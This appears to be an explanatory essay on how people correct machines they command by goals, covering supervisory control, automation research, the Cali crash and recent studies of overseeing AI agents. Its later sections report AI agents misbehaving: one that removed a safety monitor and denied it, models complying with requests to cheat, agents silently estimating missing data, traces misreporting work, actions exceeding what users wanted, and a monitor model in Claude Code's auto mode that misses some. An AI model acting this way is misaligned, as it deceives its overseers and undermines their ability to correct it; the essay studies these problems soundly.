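# What is lost for correction when people state goals instead of actions

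## Actions, goals and the ways to correct a machine

People command machines in two broad ways. An action-level command specifies the next act, such as a joystick movement, a keystroke or one line of code. A goal-level command states a result and leaves the choice of actions to the system. Goal-level commands are older than computers. The governor on an eighteenth-century steam engine, for example, held a set speed without anyone touching the valve. Autopilots, robots and AI agents have since moved far more work to that level. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a stated goal through many actions of its own, such as running commands or using a browser.

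Correction is any human act meant to change what a system is doing or has done. People who direct a system one action at a time correct it almost without thinking, because they can choose differently at each step. Once they have stated a goal instead, they have to interrupt work already under way. But they may have more attention to spare, and can sometimes change much of the work with one sentence, so it is not obvious in advance which way of working leaves people better able to correct the system.

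Suppose a shared office drive is nearly full, and someone frees space by opening folders and deleting files one at a time. A few months later the drive fills up again. This time they tell an agent to free 50 GB and leave to do something else.

### From movements to goals

Between a single movement and a bare goal there are commands that settle part of the work. Four rungs cover most cases.

| Rung | Aircraft | Robot arm | Software |
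|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Move the control column | Turn a knob to slide the gripper sideways | Press a key to select one file |
| Step | Set the autopilot to a new altitude | Start a routine that grasps and lifts a block | Delete the selected file |
| Plan | Enter a route into the flight computer, waypoint by waypoint | List the routines in order: grasp, find the hole, release | Run a script that deletes every backup older than a year |
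| Goal | Press an emergency button, after which the aircraft picks an airport and lands | Say "put the block away" | Tell an agent to free 50 GB |

Roboticists call the two extremes direct (or manual) control and supervisory control. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) describes direct control as the user controlling the robot's motion without any automated help. In supervisory control, the user gives very high-level commands and the robot needs substantial intelligence of its own. Control between these extremes is a matter of degree, and the same command can be a goal for whoever carries it out and an action for whoever gives it. For example, a new altitude is a goal for the autopilot, which has to work out the control movements, but setting it is one action among many for a pilot flying to Lisbon.

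### The person as supervisor

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in from time to time. The idea came from remote handling. In the first modern manipulators, built at Argonne National Laboratory in the 1940s, mechanical linkages carried an operator's hand movements into a sealed cell of radioactive material. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan (1967) considered manipulators that would work on the moon under command from earth, where the operator would receive signals late and could not observe the surroundings directly. They proposed a computer-controlled unit that made limited decisions on the spot while people supervised it from earth. Sheridan later added, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, that supervisory control is also useful where there is no delay, because a machine at the site can react faster than a distant person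 to an imminent collision or a slipping object.

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with human staff, in which a supervisor gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, distinguish a strict sense from a loose one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors, so it responds to new information without further instruction. The loose sense also covers a computer that only expands a command into detailed actions and carries them out without checking the results. The person at the console may be unable to tell which is happening, since everything passes through the computer either way. The difference matters considerably for correction because a system that checks its own results may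 catch an error that the other would repeat until somebody intervened.

Sheridan and Hennessy give the supervisor five roles:

- Plan: set subgoals, and decide what to hand to the computer and when to shut it down.
- Teach: give the computer its instructions. (They call this role "instruct"; "teach" is the word in Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*.)
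- Monitor: watch the automatic work and make small adjustments.
- Intervene: break into the automatic work to start a different task, handle an emergency or take manual control.
- Learn: draw on the experience to plan better next time.

These roles run at different speeds. The person monitors and adjusts in a quick inner loop, gives new instructions at longer intervals after intervening, and applies lessons to the next plan later still. Sheridan's other version of the list adds a sixth role between monitoring and intervening, which is discovering that the system has failed or finished. This role deserves to be listed separately because a person can monitor a system for an hour without noticing either.

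In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967), people at MIT used a pair of simulated fingers to move a block into a hole on a computer screen. They set the fingers' speed with two knobs and opened and closed them with switches. They could also call up three automatic routines, which grasped and lifted the block, searched for the hole, and lowered and released the block. While a routine ran, the operator's direct instructions had no effect. The operator regained control when the routine finished, or could switch it off at any moment.

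With a signal delay of 12.8 seconds, one operator's average number of commands per run fell from 24.2 by hand to 16.4 with all three routines, and the other's fell from more than 30 to 20.5. Both found the task much easier with the routines. Without the delay, the routines made the job take about 50% longer, which irritated them. They also tended to want an occasional picture while a routine was running, to check that it was doing what they had intended. Two operators and a simulated block are weak evidence about performance in general, but the experiment is useful here because of how its controls worked. While a routine ran, the operators could switch it off but could not make fine adjustments.

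Engineers also wanted a way to describe how much of the work a machine does. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that acts entirely alone. The middle levels matter most for correction: at one the computer acts only after a person approves, at the next it acts unless the person objects within a set time, and at the one above that it acts and then reports. However, a single level doesn't show which parts of the work are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore gave separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A program that ranks the largest files on the drive and then waits is highly automated in the first two functions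 and hardly at all in the last two, while the agent with its 50 GB target is highly automated in all four. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so the person who used to delete files now checks deletions instead.

### The 1997 debate

Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes were probably the first to state both sides of the question clearly, in two public debates at computing conferences in 1997, excerpted in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects and act on them in quick, small, reversible steps, with the display updating within a tenth of a second. Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, built software agents that learned a user's interests and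 acted on the user's behalf.

Shneiderman argued that people who can see all their options and predict what their actions will do feel in control, and so are willing to take responsibility for the result. He showed a display of about 4,700 juvenile justice cases in which odd lines of dots turned out to be drug arrests from one county, all processed together. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person would notice in such a display. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, he pointed to supervisory control, saying that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped.

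Maes answered that the world had outgrown the method. Computers were becoming a way into a vast, changing network, the typical user was no longer a trained professional, and there was more and more to keep track of, so at some point people would have to delegate. Even with a perfect interface for repairing her car engine, she said, she would still leave the job to a mechanic, and would not mind giving up control over the details if the result was satisfactory. In her group's Kasbah system, a user could tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD within two months, asking $12 at first, accepting no less than $9, and making no real price cuts until near the end. The $9 floor is a constraint, a limit the person sets on how the system may reach the goal, and it rules out in advance some outcomes the person would otherwise have to correct.

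Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, and said that users must understand what an agent does and be able to bypass it. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software beneath a predictable interface, like a car engine that adjusts its own fuel mixture. Maes thought much of their remaining disagreement came from working on different problems. He worked with trained users and orderly data, while she worked with casual users and the web. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the question of correction, and neither offered a measurement of how well people correct an agent compared with an interface they operate directly. Maes also limited her own claim. She thought it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing, so she had chosen applications where a mistake, such as a badly chosen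 web page, did little harm.

### Five corrections

By 2026 goal-level commands were in ordinary use well outside that limit. Agents built on large language models take a request in everyday language and carry it out through tool calls, each of which is one action on the agent's surroundings, such as editing a file or running a command. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, list scheduling meetings, booking flights and buying groceries among agents' tasks. They warn that an agent that shops can spend money in unintended ways or leak a card number, and that one that runs code can corrupt files or overwrite family photos. In robotics, vision-language-action models let people command a machine arm in much the same way. These models are neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements.

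What a person can do about such a system once it is running comes down to five kinds of act. On the shared drive they look like this:

- A stop halts the system before it has finished. The person cancels the clean-up at 20 GB.
- A redirection changes the goal or its conditions while the system keeps working. The person writes that 30 GB will do, and that the video archive is off limits.
- A step correction changes one action or one detail while the goal stays the same. The agent is about to delete a particular spreadsheet, and the person tells it to keep that one and carry on.
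- A takeover means that the person performs the actions directly, for a time or to the end. Here that is a return to opening folders and deleting files.
- An undo reverses or repairs what the system has already done, for instance by restoring files from a backup.

For someone deleting files by hand, several of these corrections are hardly separate acts. Stopping means not pressing the key again, and there is nothing to take over because nobody else has the controls. Redirecting can be harder by hand. If a colleague calls after two hundred manual deletions to say that everything from 2024 must stay, the person has to remember or reconstruct what has already gone. An agent that keeps a list of its deletions can check it against the new condition in seconds. Undoing a deletion depends mostly on the drive. A file in the recycle bin is equally easy to restore whether a person or an agent put it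 there, but an agent working through a command line may delete files without using the bin.

To correct a system, a person has to notice in time that something is wrong, and their command has to reach the system and change what it does while the change still matters. An elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, an example from Sheridan and Hennessy, meets both conditions.

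Problems become harder to notice as the work gets more complex. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in a complex system, and that the separation between levels, though efficient in normal operation, can make it very difficult to work out the system's state when something goes wrong. People who watch automation instead of doing the task also lose awareness and readiness, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's human factors standard, calls for automated systems to keep users informed of their operating mode, intent, function and output, and of any failure. For AI agents, Bansal and colleagues similarly want people to be able to find out what an agent is about to do, what it is doing now and what side effects it has had, so that they can clear up a misunderstanding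 before an irreversible action.

### Loss in principle and loss in practice

A person can lose a correction in two ways. One is a loss in principle, in which the control no longer exists. McCandlish's knobs did nothing while a routine ran, so even a skilled and alert operator could not have moved the fingers slightly to the left. Shneiderman reported another case from a leading AI researcher, who said that thirty years of work on automatic planning had failed because designers neglected the user interface. Users would immediately ask to change some of a new system's parameters, and the designers would admit that they had not included that in the interface.

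A loss in practice occurs when a control exists but people use it late, rarely or without effect. Shneiderman gave an example of this too. During one of the debates, he lent his camera to Alan Wexelblat, who pointed it at the stage and relied on the autofocus. The camera focused on a narrow area at the centre of the frame, which contained a poster behind the speakers, and almost all the pictures were unusable. Wexelblat could have corrected every shot by aiming the centre at a face, but he did not know that he needed to. Shneiderman discovered the problem only when he went through the slides afterwards.

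Losses in principle and losses in practice need different remedies. An engineer can find a loss in principle by reading the manual or trying the controls, and can repair it by adding what is missing. A loss in practice shows up only when someone watches people use the system, and adding another button may not fix it. The agent on the shared drive may have a working stop button, but if it deletes 50 GB in four minutes and the person looks at the screen after ten, the files are already gone.

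## What a stated goal leaves the system to decide

Someone who asks an agent to free 50 GB of disk space leaves it to decide which files to remove, in what order, and whether to send them to the recycle bin. The agent relies on defaults, which come from its designers, its training and whatever it can find out about the job. The person may never learn of most of these choices, which makes those choices hard to correct.

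### Counting the choices

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much a command leaves undecided. One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so a choice among four takes two bits.

Suppose a job has ten steps with four options at each. That allows 4^10 = 2^20 sequences, a little over a million, and a person who picks every step supplies 20 bits. Now suppose that 2^12 of those sequences, or 4,096, would achieve a certain goal. A person who states only the goal supplies 20 − 12 = 8 bits and delegates the other 12. Commands between these extremes supply intermediate amounts:

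| What the person specifies | Sequences still open | Bits supplied | Bits delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,048,576 | 0 | 20 |
| The goal | 4,096 | 8 | 12 |
| The goal, plus a constraint that one in four of those sequences meets | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| Every step | 1 | 20 | 0 |

A yes-or-no correction provides at most one bit of information. Someone who could only approve or reject would therefore need at least 12 answers to pick out one of the 4,096 sequences, and 12 would be enough only if each answer halved the remaining options. Predictable answers provide much less information, averaging about 0.08 bits each if a person approves 99 requests out of 100. By this argument, people who state goals give up a lot of control at once and can recover it only very gradually.

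### What the count leaves out

The arithmetic is correct, but it counts every delegated choice as a loss, including the many that people are indifferent to. A person who leaves the choice among 4,096 sequences to the system delegates 12 bits, however many of the sequences they would accept. But a system that picked at random would go wrong about 2% of the time if they would accept 4,000 of them, and 99% of the time if they would accept only 41. The loss also depends on whether the person knows the system's defaults. Someone who knows that an agent always deletes the largest files first has in effect chosen that order by giving it the job.

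A list of actions also doesn't specify the result the person wants. Suppose each of the ten steps has a 10% chance of running into something the person did not foresee, such as a file that a colleague has moved. A fixed list would then run as intended only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A system that knows the goal and checks its own results can switch to another of the 4,096 sequences. A person working step by step can also adapt, so the system's advantage is over a fixed list or a person who sees the trouble too late. Ferrell and Sheridan expected people to have this delay with manipulators on the moon.

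Knowing the goal also helps a system interpret a vague correction. A program that only executes listed actions can't tell from "Not those" what to do next. An agent that knows the goal is to free space, and that the user has just objected to losing some invoices, can move on to old software installers. Even a one-bit correction, such as a yes-or-no choice to stop, can prevent every remaining deletion.

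So the number of bits a person states is a poor measure of their control, which depends much more on whether the system makes the remaining choices as they would have wanted.

### When the plan breaks down

A commander's plan often stops fitting the situation while subordinates are out of reach, so armies also give them a statement of "commander's intent". The Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* describes this as the simplest possible account of what must be done and why, such as "take that hill, to provide cover for the unit below". The reason adds little while the plan is working, but if the hill turns out to be impassable, the subordinate knows to look for another position that covers the same unit. The institute also warns against giving two objectives without saying which matters more, as in an order to take the hill and lose no soldiers. "Free 50 GB, but don't delete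 anything people need" has the same defect if the drive holds only 30 GB that nobody needs.

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, and the researcher David Woods tested how well such statements work with four active-duty battalions. As Shattuck recounts in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commander had a week to turn it into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then spent a week writing their orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. They thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

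An investigator read each battalion's orders and wrote two situation reports describing events the plan didn't cover. In one, the companies could not complete their assigned mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, they had completed their mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to help in both cases. The battalion commanders said how they expected their subordinates to respond, and later judged the actual responses.

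Company commanders' decisions counted as a match in 17 of 32 episodes, or 53%. In three of those, the commanders had misinterpreted their information and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In three others, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it as "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, the rate falls to 11 in 32, or 34%.

The company commanders who matched their battalion commanders had generally worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, and referred to the statement of intent. Most of those who did not match never mentioned it. One ordered a move there was no time to complete, and a few would not act without more information. Others followed their instructions too literally, keeping to their assigned mission although a nearby event had put the larger goal at risk. Some pairs disagreed about what a doctrinal term such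 as "delay" meant. Shattuck found no sign that company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commander did better, though service ranged from one week to 21 months.

This is fairly strong evidence that a clear statement of purpose, given to trained people, can still fail to produce the actions its author expects. It doesn't show that stating intent made things worse, because no group worked without it. Subordinates were judged against what their superior expected, not the outcome of a battle, so one who differed might have been right. The exercise also didn't test whether battalion commanders could have corrected the mismatches by radio. It is unclear how far the figures apply to AI agents, which can reread their instructions at every step but often know less about the person's circumstances than a company commander knows about the battalion.

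### One letter at Cali

A short command can also go wrong because the person and the machine attach different meanings to it. On 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965 from Miami was descending towards Cali, Colombia, when controllers cleared it for an approach via a radio beacon called Rozo. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Boeing 757-223 near Buga*, the crew's charts gave Rozo the code "R", so they selected R in the flight computer. In the computer's database, R meant Romeo, a beacon 150 nautical miles from Rozo that used the same frequency. The aircraft turned towards Romeo and later hit a mountain 33 miles northeast of the Cali navigation beacon. Four of the 163 people on board survived, according to *Safety Recommendation* (1996) from the NTSB, the American accident investigator.

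A single letter carries less than five bits of information, yet it stood for an entire flight path. A pilot who flies the same path by hand makes many small inputs and can correct a wrong one with the next. A waypoint code doesn't allow this, because one wrong entry changes the whole path that follows from it.

The computer also made the mistake harder to see. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-223 N651AA, Wednesday 20 December 1995* reproduces the Colombian investigation's finding that two factors contributed to the accident in this way: the computer's naming differed from the charts, and selecting a direct route removed all intermediate points from the display. A third factor was that the crew flew their final correction, an emergency climb, with the speed brakes still extended.

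Cali was one accident with several causes, so it is little evidence of how often short commands go wrong. It also doesn't clearly support action-level control, because a human navigator who knew the crew meant to land at Cali within minutes would probably have questioned a beacon 150 miles away. The computer had the destination the crew entered, but it did not use their plan to land at Cali to catch the error.

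### Answering for the means

The crew at Cali would have corrected the path had they understood it in time. In other cases, people may prefer not to know how a system reaches a result. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing how people gave instructions while keeping the task the same. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by overreporting. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program through one of three interfaces.

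| Interface | What the participant chose | Share honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | What to report after each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Which number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| Training examples | One of three sample datasets: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
| Goal setting | One of seven positions on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

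In a second study of 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose to report for themselves. About half delegated, and their results were almost identical.

The dial let participants state only a goal, which was how much to cheat. They set a target total between the true sum of 35 and the maximum of 60, and the program chose which rolls to misreport, altering reports at random until it reached that target.

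The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people turning the dial at random would have chosen it 14% of the time. However, the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported rolls instead of these categories, and when they relabelled the two ends of the dial. The effect therefore seems real, but its size is hard to judge from the table.

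A full set of rules carries about 15.5 bits, a dial position 2.8 and a choice of dataset 1.6. People who chose a dataset were still more honest than those who used the dial, so the number of bits doesn't explain the difference in honesty. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that cheating feels worse when people have to spell it out. To cheat through rules, a participant has to tell the program to report a two as a six, whereas with the dial they can ask for profit and let the program do the misreporting.

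Everyday language produced much less cheating than the dial. The 390 participants who wrote instructions in their own words classed about 25% of those instructions as requests to cheat, close to the rate with explicit rules, though outside raters put the share at 40%. This matters for AI agents because people mostly instruct them in words. Stating a goal does not by itself make people careless about the means, and an interface that lets them leave out the means may do more harm.

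Human subordinates were also more likely than the models to refuse to cheat, which made them a check on the person giving the instructions. About half of the people told to cheat fully on the die rolls refused, even though they would have earned more by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old, complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instruction reduced these models' compliance more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity did.

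None of this tested correction during a task, because participants gave their instructions once and could not step in while the program was reporting. The findings relate to correction only indirectly. A person who benefits from not knowing how the system reaches a goal has little reason to watch it closely, and may not want to correct what they find. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions.

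### Reading the intent behind an instruction

AI developers have to decide how a model should handle the choices its users leave open. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the model's "best guess" when the user or developer has stated no preference. OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details while controlling side effects, for example by favouring reversible actions and acting in proportion to the objective.

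On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec to put more weight on intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use past conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone wants.

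In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail in cases its users did not anticipate, and that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. It should check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection, and it should support correction and shutdown. Mowshowitz regrets that users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects.

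OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet these aims. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that only a week earlier, the company had reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance when OpenAI tested them against an earlier version of the Spec, but those tests covered text conversations and left out agentic work, where a model has far more to decide for itself.

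An agent that infers intent can save a person some corrections, but it can also make mistakes that are harder to spot. On the shared drive, an agent told to leave the invoices alone might also spare a folder of scanned receipts, which would save the person a second correction. The same agent might infer from a conversation last spring that nobody needs the video archive any more, and delete it. Rereading the request would not reveal that mistake, because the agent's reason came from the old conversation. Editing the agent's plan before it runs can help, but only if the plan mentions the archive. Misread intent is already a familiar problem in coding sessions.

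## Noticing an error and deciding to step in

Before any of the five corrections can begin, a person has to see that something is wrong and decide that it is worth stepping in. People who delete files by hand have to read each file's name to find it, whereas people who give the job to an agent can get their 50 GB of free space without reading its list of deletions. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared people who control a system by hand with people who watch automation do it, and more recently they have begun to study people who supervise AI agents.

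### Out of the loop

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend decisions. They varied how much control people had over the system's choices, then measured how long people took to decide without it after it failed. Slower decisions went together with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what is happening in a task and what is likely to happen next. Intermediate levels of automation preserved awareness better than full automation.

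This may happen because people watch less carefully once they trust a system, because they lose skill, or because automation removes feedback they used to rely on. Endsley and Kiris thought the lost awareness most likely came from a shift from active to passive processing. A person who chooses a route has to look up and weigh the relevant facts, while a person who only watches the choice does not. Similarly, people in memory experiments remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read. If this explanation is right, giving people a part in the decisions would help more than telling them to watch more closely.

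In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off suggested by later experiments: more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails, because people have lost awareness of the situation. This is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees have further to fall. The evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For every measure, the researchers calculated an average rank correlation, from −1 (the measure always fell as automation increased) to +1 (it always rose).

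| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These correlations give the direction of the effects but not their size. The researchers ranked conditions by whether the differences between them were statistically significant, so a large loss and a small one counted the same. The experiments also disagreed. Of the 11 that covered situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect, and two found that it rose.

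The failures in the second row were complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task themselves. These are hard to overlook, so that row probably reflects how well people recovered more than how well they noticed. The row on situation awareness is more relevant to errors that are easier to miss, such as when an agent deletes the wrong files but keeps working.

The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of them appear to have measured such performance. A goal-level command by definition leaves the choice of action to the system, so this would be the most important number for the present question if it were solid.

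### Students and licensed operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these results apply to complex workplaces. They point out that 14 of the 18 experiments used only students, and that one of the other four gave military personnel a task unrelated to their expertise. The experiment with air traffic controllers found no significant effect of automation on any measure, including awareness and recovery from failure. The one with airline pilots found that automation improved routine performance, but it produced no results on recovery.

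Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They put expert operators through realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room. Their earlier article previews what appears to be the same experiment, in which licensed operators worked with four levels of automation in their operating procedures. More automation had no significant effect on routine performance or workload, and it improved situation awareness by a large margin, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

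Wickens and colleagues replied that aspects of the simulation, the measures and the results limited what anyone could conclude from the experiment. According to their title, they accept that it found no effect but do not consider it a proper test. The preview gives them some support, because it has no figure for performance after a return to manual control, when the lumberjack effect is supposed to cause harm. The null results with controllers and other professionals are also weaker evidence than they look, because the ranking method records "no significant difference" as zero, and a small experiment can produce that zero by missing a real effect.

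The out-of-the-loop problem seems real for people with a few hours of practice at an unfamiliar task. It is much less certain for trained crews who know their plant and have good displays. Most people who use AI agents fall between these two groups. They may know the subject well, but few have any training in supervising an agent.

### A copilot and an agent compared

Programmers can now choose between a copilot, which suggests code and answers questions but leaves them to decide what to use and run it, and a coding agent, which edits the files and runs the commands itself. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in spring 2025 with 20 students who used GitHub Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Each student worked for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with an agent called OpenHands, in random order, on the same type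 of task. Some students fixed bugs in large existing projects, some added features to them, and others gathered and analysed data from the web.

Participants solved 25% of tasks correctly with the copilot and 60% with the agent. Among the correct solutions, the average time a person spent fell from 25.1 minutes with the copilot to 12.5 with the agent. Including the time the agent spent working raises the second average to 27.9 minutes, so the agent freed people's attention but didn't finish sooner. Some participants had nothing to do in the freed time, and one complained of "just kind of sitting there".

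Understanding went the other way, with 55% of participants saying they understood the copilot's output better than the agent's. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and it reflects only how well people felt they understood, since nobody tested them on the code. But their behaviour fits the result. Participants always ran the code themselves when using the copilot, but tended to ask the agent to run it and then explain what it had changed. One had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another participant said that the copilot's bad code and errors had helped them understand the changes, which is close to what Endsley and Kiris would predict.

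The agent did leave fewer errors to correct, and no one who tried the two data analysis problems with the copilot solved either of them. But people using the agent understood less about how they had reached their results, which mattered because 40% of the agent's tasks were still incorrect or incomplete. They were also first-time users of an agent that is now well over a year old, and more practice might have narrowed the gap in understanding.

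### Checking a finished answer

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether people notice an agent's mistakes. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and leaves a trace, a record of its plan, actions and reasons, with screenshots. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser and approve important actions, so they have the controls they need for most corrections.

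In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One asked how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. An obstacle like this is easy to miss because the agent still produces a total, which looks the same whether the agent found every price or estimated one.

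The trace could also mislead people. One participant asked for side dishes to go with a pizza. The trace recorded three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

Some people noticed a problem and let it pass. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Another had asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, got five of the six, and judged that good enough. The second decision seems reasonable, since finding the sixth recipe might have taken longer than it was worth. The aquarium user took more of a risk, because they had reason to doubt the answer and did not know how wrong it might be.

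Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But a list of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried out one of them badly, and many agents offer such a list as evidence of their work.

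For the last study, the researchers built a new display around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants used both this display and a copy of the ordinary one. They judged four answers with each, half of them wrong, and had about five minutes per answer.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
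| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. People accepted just as many errors with the new display as with the ordinary one, and they were considerably more confident in the errors they accepted. The new display's small advantage in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which people had rejected with the ordinary display.

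The way the researchers wrote the checklists may partly explain this. The checklists followed the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as complete, the checklist showed a green tick beside it. Such a summary can make an accurate trace quicker to read, but it can't reveal that a trace is wrong. Twelve participants are also too few to show whether the display modestly helps or hurts accuracy. The study may overestimate how well people check in everyday use, because participants knew their job was to look for errors, and several said they would make less effort in ordinary use.

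### Approving actions one at a time

Another method is to ask the person before each action, so that they don't have to notice anything unprompted. This restores part of action-level control, since the agent proposes each step and the person allows or refuses it. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, asks by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have approved many actions stop paying close attention to what they approve.

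The 93% figure doesn't prove fatigue by itself, because a perfectly careful user would also accept 93% of the proposed actions if that share were fine. Showing fatigue would require knowing how often people approve actions they would have refused had they read them properly, and Anthropic gives no estimate of that. Fatigue is still plausible, since someone who has approved thirty harmless commands in a row has little reason to expect the next one to delete a shared folder, and the prompt looks much the same.

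Users who tire of the prompts can confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but they then have to set up each new capability. They can also switch the prompts off, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is a compromise in which a second AI model handles the approvals. Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without review. The second model checks most other actions against the user's messages and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user did not authorise. When an action is blocked, Claude Code looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user.

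Anthropic tested this arrangement on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

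The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, and the model may do better or worse on those. Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement for people who had turned the prompts off, and arguably a step backwards for people who read every prompt with care. That seems fair, but it is unclear how many people still read every prompt with care after a few months.

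### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026, provides some evidence on that. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approvals in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next.

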